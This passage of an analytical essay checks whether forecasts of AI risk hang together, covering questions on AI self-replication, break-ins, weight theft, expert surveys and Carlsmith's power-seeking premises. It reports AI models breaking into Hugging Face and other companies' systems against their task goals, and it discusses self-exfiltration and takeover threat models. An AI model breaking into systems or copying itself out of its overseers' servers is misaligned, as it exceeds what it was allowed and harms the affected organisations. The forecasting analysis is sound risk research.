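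A strict judge might still refuse to count rented servers, because the title compares the AI to a computer virus and the fine print refers to "infected" devices, which suggests that the copies are unwelcome. An agent that opened its cloud account under a false name might also, in a sense, have gained unauthorised access. Manifold's *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* avoids most of this doubt because the replication must be against the intentions of the new hardware's user.

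A deliberate release could also satisfy one question without satisfying the others. The 50-device question counts an AI virus that someone releases on purpose. If a criminal built one to break into any computer it could reach, it would gain unauthorised access in the ordinary sense. But the date question is about systems outside the AI's "designated environment", and the criminal designated the whole internet, so these break-ins may not count. The 2033 question requires independent action, which its background text explains as action without human guidance, so a virus that does exactly what its maker designed it to do might not qualify.

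The apparent contradiction therefore depends on how someone reads the questions:

| Reading | Relation between the events | What 82% and 70% imply |
|---|---|---|
| Replication counts only if the AI breaks into devices it was not meant to enter | Nested | A contradiction of 12 points |
| Rented or volunteered devices also count | Overlapping | At least 12% for replication without any unauthorised access |
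| A released virus counts as replicating but not as leaving its designated environment | Overlapping | At least 12% for replication while no AI leaves its designated environment |

The second reading removes the contradiction, but it implies beliefs that few people would accept if they thought about them. A forecaster who gives 70% to unauthorised access before 2030 has 30% left for futures without it, and at least 12 of those 30 points must go to futures in which an AI still spreads to 50 devices. The forecaster must therefore believe that, if no AI breaks into an outside system before 2030, there is at least a 40% chance that one will have spread itself widely by lawful means. With the November figure of 63%, that minimum rises to 51%.

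The third reading is easier to defend, because criminals could release AI viruses even if every other AI stayed where its owner put it, but 40% still seems high.

Manifold's two forecasts don't contradict each other. In April 2025 its traders gave an 88% chance to a reported AI break-in before 2033 and an 82% chance to an AI spreading to 50 devices before 2030. Both can be right even if every such spread involves a reported break-in, but that would leave only a 6% chance of a reported break-in before 2033 without an AI having spread to 50 devices before 2030. Breaking into one computer is much easier than spreading to 50, and the deadline is three years later. In both comparisons the 82% looks too high.

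Theft is less closely linked to replication. A self-replicating AI could run on a model that its developer published freely, so a replication question can resolve yes without anyone stealing or leaking a frontier lab's weights. The events coincide when a lab's own secret model copies itself out. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, calls this self-exfiltration and defines it as an AI making a copy of itself that can run outside the servers where its overseers meant it to stay. The judge would also have to decide whether a model can "leak" itself.

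Dean also polled security professionals at workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and reports a strong consensus that current security is far from adequate against such an attacker. Theft by a state is one kind of theft, so anyone who thinks it likely should give the Metaculus question on theft or leaks at least as high a probability.

The market on theft before 2027 covers fewer events and a shorter period than that Metaculus question, so its 41% is consistent with the question's 68%. But the difference leaves only 27 percentage points for three more years, in which any leak or undisclosed theft would also count. If no lab discloses a theft before 2027, these forecasts imply at most a 46% chance of a theft or leak by 2030. That is possible, but the risk would have to fall sharply after 2026.

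The 60% forecast for high-risk systems by the end of 2045 is consistent with the 95% forecast for an AI break-in before 2033, despite the later deadline, because the high-risk market has stricter conditions. Manifold requires a deployed AI to gain access, or give someone else access, to a system that is restricted because misuse could do serious harm. A government body or international organisation must also treat the event as a serious breach. An AI that guessed the password to a small company's mail server might resolve the 2033 question as yes, but it would not count towards the high-risk market.

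### Disaster forecasts that nest more cleanly

Questions about how many people die are easier to put in order. The Metaculus user Tamay created the Ragnarök Question Series in 2018 to forecast global catastrophes, defined as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. Near extinction also requires the fall to reach at least 95% within 25 years, so any event that meets this definition also meets the first.

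It is still easy to compare the wrong pair of forecasts. Metaculus has shown 2% for human extinction on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), where AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most mental tasks. It has also shown 1% for the death of 95% or more of humanity in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, but that forecast applies only if a global climate disaster occurs. The two would contradict each other if they referred to the same circumstances, but they don't, so a forecaster can easily hold both.

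A better match for the 2% is jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), which stood at 1% in the same month, October 2025. If AGI arrives before 2095 and humans are extinct five years later, they are also extinct before 2100. So the extinction probability must be at least 2% times the probability that AGI arrives before 2095. If the extinction probability is 1%, AGI has at most a 50% chance of arriving before 2095. That is hard to reconcile with *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an analysis of posted forecasts, which found that forecasters on the two sites gave AGI about a 50% or higher chance of arriving before 2030.

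This is close to a real contradiction, but rounding could explain much of it. Before rounding, the two numbers might have been 1.4% and 1.6%, which would only require the probability of AGI before 2095 to be at most 88%. The AGI question also had far fewer forecasters, 142 compared with about 1,800 for the other.

Other parts of the series fit together well. The readings in the table date from around autumn 2025. They include 30% from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) for AI being the cause if a catastrophe occurs, and 26% from Metaculus (2022) for an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of people.

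| Event before 2100 | Probability | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years | 33% | Posted |
| The same, because of AI | 9.9% | 33% × 30% |
| AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people | 2.6% | 9.9% × 26% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2% | Posted |

Apart from small differences in wording, each event is a special case of the one above it, and the probabilities fall as they should. With different readings, they might not have fallen by a wide margin. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave the last conditional probability as 57% in December 2024, and Metaculus' own listing of the question gave it as 45% some days later. With 57%, the product would have been 5.6%, more than twice as high.

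Forecasts for two related events can look contradictory but be consistent if the more extreme event has the lower probability. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* lists Metaculus forecasts that "seem to contradict each other", among them 0.3% for extinction before 2100 and 12.16% for a population decline of more than 95%. Extinction is one form of such a decline, so its probability should be lower. Together, the two forecasts imply that a decline of this size would end in extinction only about one time in forty. That fits the view that small groups would survive almost anything, but not the view that a hostile AI would hunt down the survivors.

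The second number also depends on how Metaculus combines forecasts. The ordinary community prediction was 12.16%, but weighting forecasters by their track records gave 3.66%.

*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the series, gives a lower chance of near extinction by 2100 from all causes than from AI alone. Its table from September 2023 gives 3.39% for AI, but the total below the table is about 1.9%. The total seems not to have been updated with the table. When the post first appeared in June 2022, the AI figure was 1.56%, which is consistent with a total of 1.9%. Combining the 2023 figures, and assuming independence as the post does, gives about 3.7%.

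In a series of Manifold markets on AI disasters before 2029, one user applied the same criteria to different numbers of deaths. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found probabilities of 56% for at least 10,000 deaths and 55% for at least 1,000, although any disaster that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one. This one-point gap is smaller than the 12-point gap between replication and access, but no reading of the criteria can explain it. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

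### Small crowds and old numbers

Manifold and Metaculus have different users, so a gap between their forecasts may only reflect disagreement between those users. This also happens within a single site. A reply under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* says that Metaculus forecasts on related questions can be "fairly inconsistent" because different users answer each one. On Manifold, two questions about AI wiping out humanity before 2030 stood at 13% and 5%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that the better-known one, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, may have attracted people who share his pessimism. The two markets also gave traders different incentives.

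With so few forecasters, one participant can move a forecast a lot. Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had two forecasters in February 2025 and a median of 5 November 2026. By mid-2025 a third had joined, and Metaculus showed 13 May 2026, almost six months earlier. On the theft question, the median rose from 57% to 68% while the number of forecasters rose from six to seven. In the May 2026 market on stolen weights, a trading bot whose estimate was 18% spent 78 units of play money and moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%.

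Forecasts from larger crowds are steadier but can still change sharply. The median on the AI catastrophe question fell from 57% to 45% while the number of forecasters rose from 230 to 241. In the later reading, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 13% to 86%, so the median hardly represented a common opinion.

The 82% for replication has the opposite problem, since it didn't move at all. Between the end of January and April 2025, one trader joined and the total amount traded rose from 2,410 to 2,415 units of play money, so the April price is effectively a January price. The market also had no Metaculus forecast to follow, although its question was copied from Metaculus.

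The forecast for unauthorised access, the other half of the comparison, changed quickly. Around June 2025 its median date was 6 June 2029, which implies a probability of roughly 58% before 2030 if the curve was about as steep as in July. The probability rose to 70% in July and fell to 63% in November. The gap from the January price would have been 24 points using the June figure, 12 using July's and 19 using November's.

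The gap is poor evidence that any forecaster was inconsistent, because there may be no one who answered both questions. The inconsistency is a problem for a reader who accepts both posted numbers and uses them together, for example in a risk assessment. That reader has to decide which number to change or which meaning of replication to adopt.

### What the Hugging Face break-in should change

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in is a good reason to revise every linked forecast at once, though by very different amounts.

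| Question | Last forecast before July 2026 | Effect of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains unauthorised access outside its environment | About 63% before 2030 | Rises to 100% |
| Report of independent unauthorised access before 2033 | 95% | Rises to 100% if the AI acted independently |
| AI copies itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030 | 82% | Should rise, by an amount the posted forecasts don't determine |
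| Theft or leak of a frontier lab's weights before 2030 | 68% | Rises slightly |
| AI gains access to restricted high-risk systems by end of 2045 | 60% | Should rise, but the criteria are probably not met |

Whether the models acted independently is open to dispute, since OpenAI had asked them to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. The published accounts support answering yes. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents.

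On learning that an AI has gained unauthorised access, a consistent forecaster should change their replication forecast to the probability they had already given to replication if such access occurred. The posted forecasts are 82% for replication and 70% for access, so the probability of both must be between 52% and 70%. Dividing by 70% gives a conditional probability between 74% and 100%, so the replication forecast could even fall from 82% to 74% without inconsistency.

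Lowering the probability of replication after a break-in would make little sense, because the forecaster would have to believe that replication is certain if no AI ever breaks in. Raising it to 100% would make little sense either, because it would mean that one break-in guarantees replication. If 82% was a sensible starting point, a sensible revision lies between 82% and 100%. A forecaster who thought 82% far too high could start from 30%, revise upwards after the break-in, and still end up well below the market. The date of the break-in also matters, because one in 2026 leaves more than three years for a virus to follow, while one in December 2029 would leave almost none.

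The break-in also removes the original contradiction. Unauthorised access now has a probability of 100%, so the 82% forecast for replication is consistent with it, however the questions' terms are read. Nobody had to reconsider the replication forecast, and it is as doubtful as before.

The incident's effect on theft forecasts depends on what the models took. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the models had copied out any of OpenAI's own weights. If a forecaster accepts that 7% and gives a 65% chance of a theft or leak before 2030 if none is confirmed in this incident, their total probability of a theft or leak is 7% + 93% × 65%, or about 67%. Separately, the incident might raise the 65% by showing that labs are less secure than people thought.

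The high-risk market probably stays open because it excludes laboratory demonstrations, and the OpenAI models were still in internal testing. But the models entered real systems, and the market's rules allow some tests to count if an official body later treats them as genuine breaches.

The date question is difficult for a different reason, because later disclosures can change the answer. Willison (2026) links to a report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, which Google confirmed only months later. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in. If those break-ins meet the criteria, an AI gained unauthorised access at least a month before the Hugging Face incident. A question about when such access was first reported would still resolve to July, unless someone finds an earlier report.

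Either date was early compared with the forecast. In November 2025 the forecast gave a 25% chance by 8 April 2027, and spreading that chance evenly over the intervening months gives only about 12% by mid-July 2026. Sentinel, a forecasting group, wrote that many of its forecasters were surprised by the "scale and audacity" of the break-in, even though they knew that models had cheated on tests before. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos as an apparent break in the trend of AI capabilities, which forecasters in 2025 could hardly have fully anticipated. Events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight, so a single early break-in isn't strong evidence that the 2025 forecast was badly made.

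## Surveys and tournaments of experts

Different people answered the posted questions on replication and unauthorised access, so the gap between the two forecasts may only reflect disagreement between forecasters. Researchers can avoid this problem in a survey by splitting a large group at random and giving each part a differently worded question. The parts should hold much the same opinions on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions.

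*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but their 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116.

Both forecasts are now outdated. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published them only in 2025, and Grace and colleagues note that by then the median date for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus had moved from 2039 to 2031 in two years. But the 69-year gap between the two forecasts is still hard to explain.

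### Every task and every occupation

The earlier event in the survey, termed high-level machine intelligence, occurs when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The later event, full automation of labour, occurs when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents were told to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

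| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| Answers analysed in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat humans at every task can also do every job. The definition of full automation even calls an occupation "the task". Full automation must therefore be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given date. It might come sooner, because some tasks belong to no occupation.

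The forecasts have this the wrong way round. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047. If probability accumulates evenly between 2037 and 2116, they gave full automation about a 15% chance by the same year. The 35-point gap is nearly three times the gap between replication and unauthorised access.

Chance is not a plausible cause of the gap. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, the organisers sent questions to only 5–50% of respondents so that they could ask more questions. They assigned them at random, so neither question went mainly to optimists. The gap also exceeded 60 years in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023).

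Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. They suggest that respondents may see the two as less closely connected than the definitions imply, and they note two differences in how the survey presented the questions.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The risk of a war that stopped AI research would therefore lower the forecast for full automation but not the one for high-level machine intelligence. To explain the whole gap, though, the risk of disruption would have to be very high. If there were no disruption before 2047, a coherent forecaster would give full automation at least the 50% chance given to high-level machine intelligence. Since the overall forecast for full automation was only 15%, the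 chance of no disruption could be at most 30%, which makes the chance of disruption at least 70%. I doubt that many AI researchers believed that in 2023.

The two groups also differed in what they had just been thinking about. Respondents asked about full automation first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. They most often chose computing and mathematical jobs, followed by science and healthcare. By the time they reached the question about all occupations, they had in mind the hardest case they could think of. The survey didn't ask the other respondents to look for the hardest task.

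This probably explains only part of the gap. In the paper's chart of milestones, surgeon and AI researcher also come after high-level machine intelligence. So respondents expected machines to do every task before they could do either of these jobs, and they gave those two forecasts before they had to search for the last occupation. People seem to give later dates whenever they think about jobs. Perhaps they picture a surgeon's responsibility for the patient as well as the operation, despite being told to consider only feasibility. Asking the same people both questions side by side would show how many still give different dates once they see the gap.

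### Asking for years or for probabilities

The survey also tested two formats for asking about the same event. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance of the event within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A coherent forecaster's answers in both formats would fit a single curve of probability against time.

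The half of respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in 2040. The half who gave probabilities put it twice as far away, at 34 years, in 2057. The published estimate of 2047 falls between these dates because it comes from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging all the curves.

Question format can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the researchers asked both questions in both formats. But changing the format alone can move the forecast date by 17 years, so a difference of five or ten years between two surveys with different formats is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

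Some respondents contradicted themselves within a single question. Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 people, about 7% of those who answered such questions, because the probability fell as the deadline moved later. A few of these people had apparently tried to divide 100% among the three dates. Excluding their answers makes sense for estimating dates, but it is part of the reason the published curves don't fall with later deadlines. These contradictions were easy to notice because the three numbers were next to one another.

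### Extinction, with and without a cause

Another set of questions was about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives results for three wordings, and each respondent saw at most one.

| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
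| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. But its median probability was twice as high, and the 2022 survey had the same two medians.

The doubling of the median makes the effect look larger than it is. The share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more was 47% for AI advances in general and 51% for loss of control. That four-point difference took the share past half, so the median jumped from one round number to the next, 5% to 10%.

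The means are a better guide. They differ by 3.2 points in the 2023 survey, about 2.7 standard errors, and by 4.8 points in the smaller 2022 survey, about 1.8 standard errors. Two differences of that size in the same direction are unlikely to be chance, so the contradiction is real but modest. It probably arises because naming a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year question has a lower mean than the question without a deadline, as consistency requires.

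Nearly everyone also answered a broader question that asked them to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. This time the same people gave both kinds of answer, but they could defend the difference if they thought that less capable AI might cause extinction, or that permanent disempowerment might not be extremely bad. I suspect the question format explains more of the difference, because people tend to give an outcome a smaller share when they also have to assign shares to four others.

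One respondent, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that the scenarios were unclear about what the hypothetical AI could do and when. Katja Grace replied that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. The survey does show that the concern is widespread, but people who picture different disasters can't give fully consistent probabilities.

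Comparisons with other groups are much less informative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the general extinction question. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and had seen two more years of AI progress. Even a 3-point difference between random samples of one group is a sign of incoherence, but the 34-point difference between these two groups is not, because they differ in so many other ways.

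### What medians and means do to coherent answers

As in the earlier example of theft and leaks, medians of coherent forecasts can contradict one another in real surveys. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, had to add up to 100%. The medians, in that order, were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 60%. In 2023 the medians within various groups of respondents, such as academics or people educated in Asia, added up to between 75% and 83%.

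Contradictions can also arise when one question combines two others. Here three coherent forecasters estimate how likely a leading model's weights are to get out first through theft, first through a leak, or by either route.

| | Theft first | Leak first | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Forecaster 2 | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 60% |
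| Mean | 23.3% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.8% | 18.8% | 45.2% |

The medians are incoherent. A bettor who bought the first two contracts for 10 cents each and sold the third for 60 cents would gain 40 cents whatever happened, or 13.3 cents per dollar staked. Two forecasters think the weights will probably get out, but they disagree about how, so most of the forecasters consider each route unlikely.

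Taking the mean avoids this because averaging the forecasters' tables of atoms cell by cell produces another table with no negative cells and a total of 100%. Each averaged forecast is a sum of cells in that table, so the averaged forecasts are coherent too. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds because it gives more weight to confident answers, but its results can be incoherent. In this example, it gives the first two events probabilities that add up to 37.5%, but it gives a 45.2% probability that at least one of them happens, which should not exceed that sum.

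If Forecaster 3 skips the last question, the mean for "either" rises to 60%, while the other two means still add up to 46.7%. The guarantee for means also doesn't cover averages of conditional forecasts, because an average of ratios usually differs from the ratio of the averages.

When probabilities are tiny, a researcher who uses means to keep aggregates coherent may have to let one person determine the result. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. A reply under the summary gives the highest first-round answer as 21.9%. Among 80 people, that one answer adds about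 0.27 percentage points to the mean, more than 2,000 times the median.

Medians preserve nesting if the same people answer both questions. Suppose everyone gives the narrower event no higher a probability than the wider one, and the median for the wider event is 20%. At least half of the people gave the wider event 20% or less, so they also gave the narrower event 20% or less, and its median can't be above 20%.

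A reversed order is therefore a useful diagnostic. If one panel answers two nested questions and the narrower event has the higher median, at least one panellist has contradicted themselves or read the questions differently, because taking medians can't reverse the order by itself. But medians in the right order don't show that every panellist is coherent. If three people give a narrower and a wider event 5% and 10%, 30% and 20%, and 1% and 40%, the medians are 5% and 20%, even though the second person is incoherent.

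### Eighteen risks of at least 10%

Overlapping events also make it difficult to combine many separate risks into an overall one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a study by MIT and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025 and could see one another's reasoning before revising. For each risk they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

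The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. On average, 18 of the 24 risks were given at least a 10% probability of reaching that level by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

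Nobody asked the experts how likely it is that at least one of these catastrophes happens. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against inferring a high probability from the 18 figures, since the catastrophes are probably correlated. The probability must be at least 21.5%, the figure for the most likely single risk. There is no upper limit below 100%, because the 18 figures add up to far more than that.

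If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

This rises to about 93% if we use the published figures for the five most severe risks and assume 5% for each of the six below 10%.

But the risks are far from independent. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If a company had released that AI too early to beat a rival, the disaster might also count under competitive dynamics, which stood at 16.6%. Many of the risks also depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose there is a 25% chance that development is reckless. If it is, each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of becoming catastrophic, and if it isn't, none of them can. Each risk then has a 10% probability overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 25%.

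The expected number of catastrophic risks helps narrow the possibilities because it doesn't depend on correlation. It is the sum of the probabilities, which is at least 2.5.

| Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of the 24 risks that turn catastrophic if any does |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | 11.6 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 93% | 2.7 |

The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at its logical minimum only if any catastrophe involved about half of the categories at once, which seems too many. If a typical catastrophe fell under three or four categories, the chance of at least one would be roughly 60–80%.

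That would follow if one person held all 24 probabilities, but each expert rated only the risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be particularly worried about the areas they work in. If the weapons specialists worry mostly about weapons and the economists mostly about inequality, the averages could all be above 10% without any expert thinking that the overall risk is much higher. For the same reason, not every expert has to accept even 21.5% as a minimum.

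Public accounts of the study reported different numbers. The University of Queensland (2026) gave a cautious figure, announcing that experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". That is close to the probabilities of the two highest risks, but the emphasis on deaths is misleading because the study's definition of catastrophe also includes a $100 billion loss that kills nobody.

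### Comparison with direct estimates

Other forecasters have answered a question closer to the "at least one" question. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

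Experts and superforecasters also said that, if such an event occurs, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. This implies an overall probability by 2031 of about 15.5% for the experts (62% × 25%) and 17.5% for the superforecasters. If they took "occurs" to include events after 2050, the figures could be higher, but not above 25%. These figures are products of medians, so they may not match any individual's forecast, but they give a fair idea of the panel's opinion.

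The definitions need some care:

| | MIT and Queensland study | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Damage to democracy, rights or privacy | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Form of the harm | Any harm from one of 24 risks | An AI-driven event |
| Deadline | Late 2030 | 2031 for the early estimate |

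Setting aside harm to democracy, rights and privacy, a catastrophe as MIT and Queensland define it should nearly always count as one of the institute's harm events, because an event that kills a million people also kills at least 50. A catastrophe should therefore be no more likely than a harm event. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe is just about compatible with a 15–25% chance of a harm event. The 85% chance of catastrophe calculated by assuming independence is not compatible with it, unless most of the catastrophes would kill few people and cost less than $100 billion.

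Gradual harm might explain some of the difference. Fraud or growing inequality could cost $100 billion without any single event that a forecaster would recognise. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the institute's experts expected $35 billion for 2028 even if AI progress is slow. Five years of such losses would pass $100 billion, although AI would cause only part of them.

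Tournament forecasts of AI catastrophe are far lower. Saeri and colleagues cite a range of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but a catastrophe in those forecasts meant about 800 million deaths. An event 800 times as deadly should be much less likely, so the lower figures are not evidence of a contradiction.

### Order by severity and by date

The institute's panel and its 2022 tournament both included nested questions, so both can be tested for reversed medians. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In the tournament, extinction included a fall in the human population below 5,000.

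| Event and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe if AI progress is slow, experts 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe if AI progress is rapid, experts 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause if AI progress is rapid, experts 2026 | – | – | 15% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters 2022 | 0.01% | – | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters 2022 | 0.0001% | – | 0.38% |

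Every pair is in the right order. The probabilities rise with later deadlines, extinction is less likely than catastrophe, and catastrophe from AI is less likely than catastrophe from any cause. The 62% for a harm event by 2050 is also far above the 5% for an AI catastrophe by then, even with rapid progress. The panel's forecasts on democracy are also consistent. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least five will be.

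These results suggest that the medians are coherent, but they don't show that every panellist was. They also come from questions where the order is easy to see, because almost anyone will notice that 2100 is later than 2050. It takes more thought to see that "every task" includes "every occupation".

Coherent forecasts can still imply surprising beliefs. The superforecasters' figures imply that about one in 100 AI catastrophes by 2030 would end in extinction, compared with nearly one in five by 2100. They must have expected later catastrophes to be much more likely to cause extinction, presumably because the AI would be more capable. They also gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% probability, almost twice that of an AI catastrophe, yet gave nuclear extinction only about a tenth of the probability of AI extinction. Both judgments can be right, because a nuclear war could leave many survivors.

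The rise in the 2030 figures between the tournament and the 2026 survey is not a contradiction either, since different people answered three and a half years apart. Such changes are easier to interpret when the same panel answers a question again. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the first time in the survey reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which repeated a question from the summer of 2025.

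The tournament's forecasts for AI progress are harder to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute gives three medians for superforecasters:

| Event | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a two-hour Turing test and three tests of knowledge, coding and game-playing | 50% | 2060 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% | 2070 |
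| World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.75% | 2070 |

None of these forecasts breaks a rule of probability. Passing four tests is much easier than replacing all human labour, so 50% and 13% can both be right. The other two forecasts imply that in at least 71% of the futures where AI replaces human labour by 2070, or changes the world as much, there is no year of such growth by then. That is possible if the change comes in the late 2060s or if something else holds the economy back, though many economists would want to know what that is.

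The superforecasters also predicted hardware prices, spending on AI training and improvements in algorithms. These are inputs to a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on that scale. With the superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's own estimate of the computing power required, the model gives about a 35% chance by 2070. When asked directly, the same group gave 3.75%. The superforecasters never endorsed the model, and someone who thinks computing power alone won't produce such an AI can accept both figures. But anyone who accepts both the model and the inputs would have to raise the direct forecast more than ninefold.

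## Chains of conditional forecasts

Many estimates of AI risk come from a chain of forecasts. The analyst splits a disaster into steps, gives each step a probability assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI system escapes before 2030, a 40% chance that an escaped system copies itself across many outside computers, and a 25% chance of serious harm if a system has escaped and spread. The product is 30% × 40% × 25% = 3%. When asked directly how likely AI is to cause serious harm before 2030, she answers 6%.

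She hasn't contradicted herself, because AI can do serious harm in other ways:

| Route | Chance of the route | Chance of serious harm on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system escapes and spreads | 12% | 25% | 3.0% |
| A system escapes but doesn't spread | 18% | 5% | 0.9% |
| No system escapes | 70% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.0% |

A direct answer below 3% would have broken the nesting rule. She would also have contradicted herself if the 6% had been for harm from a system that had escaped and spread, because that is the event in the chain. She could then remove the contradiction by doubling the chance of spreading to 80%, doubling the chance of harm to 50%, or halving her direct answer to 3%.

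### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used a chain of six premises to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The premises concern "APS systems", his term for AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them.

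Other people then estimated their own probabilities for the premises. They included the philosopher David Thorstad, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and a group of superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment. Carlsmith reports the superforecasters' final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

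| Premise, given all earlier ones | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
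| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 0.5% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
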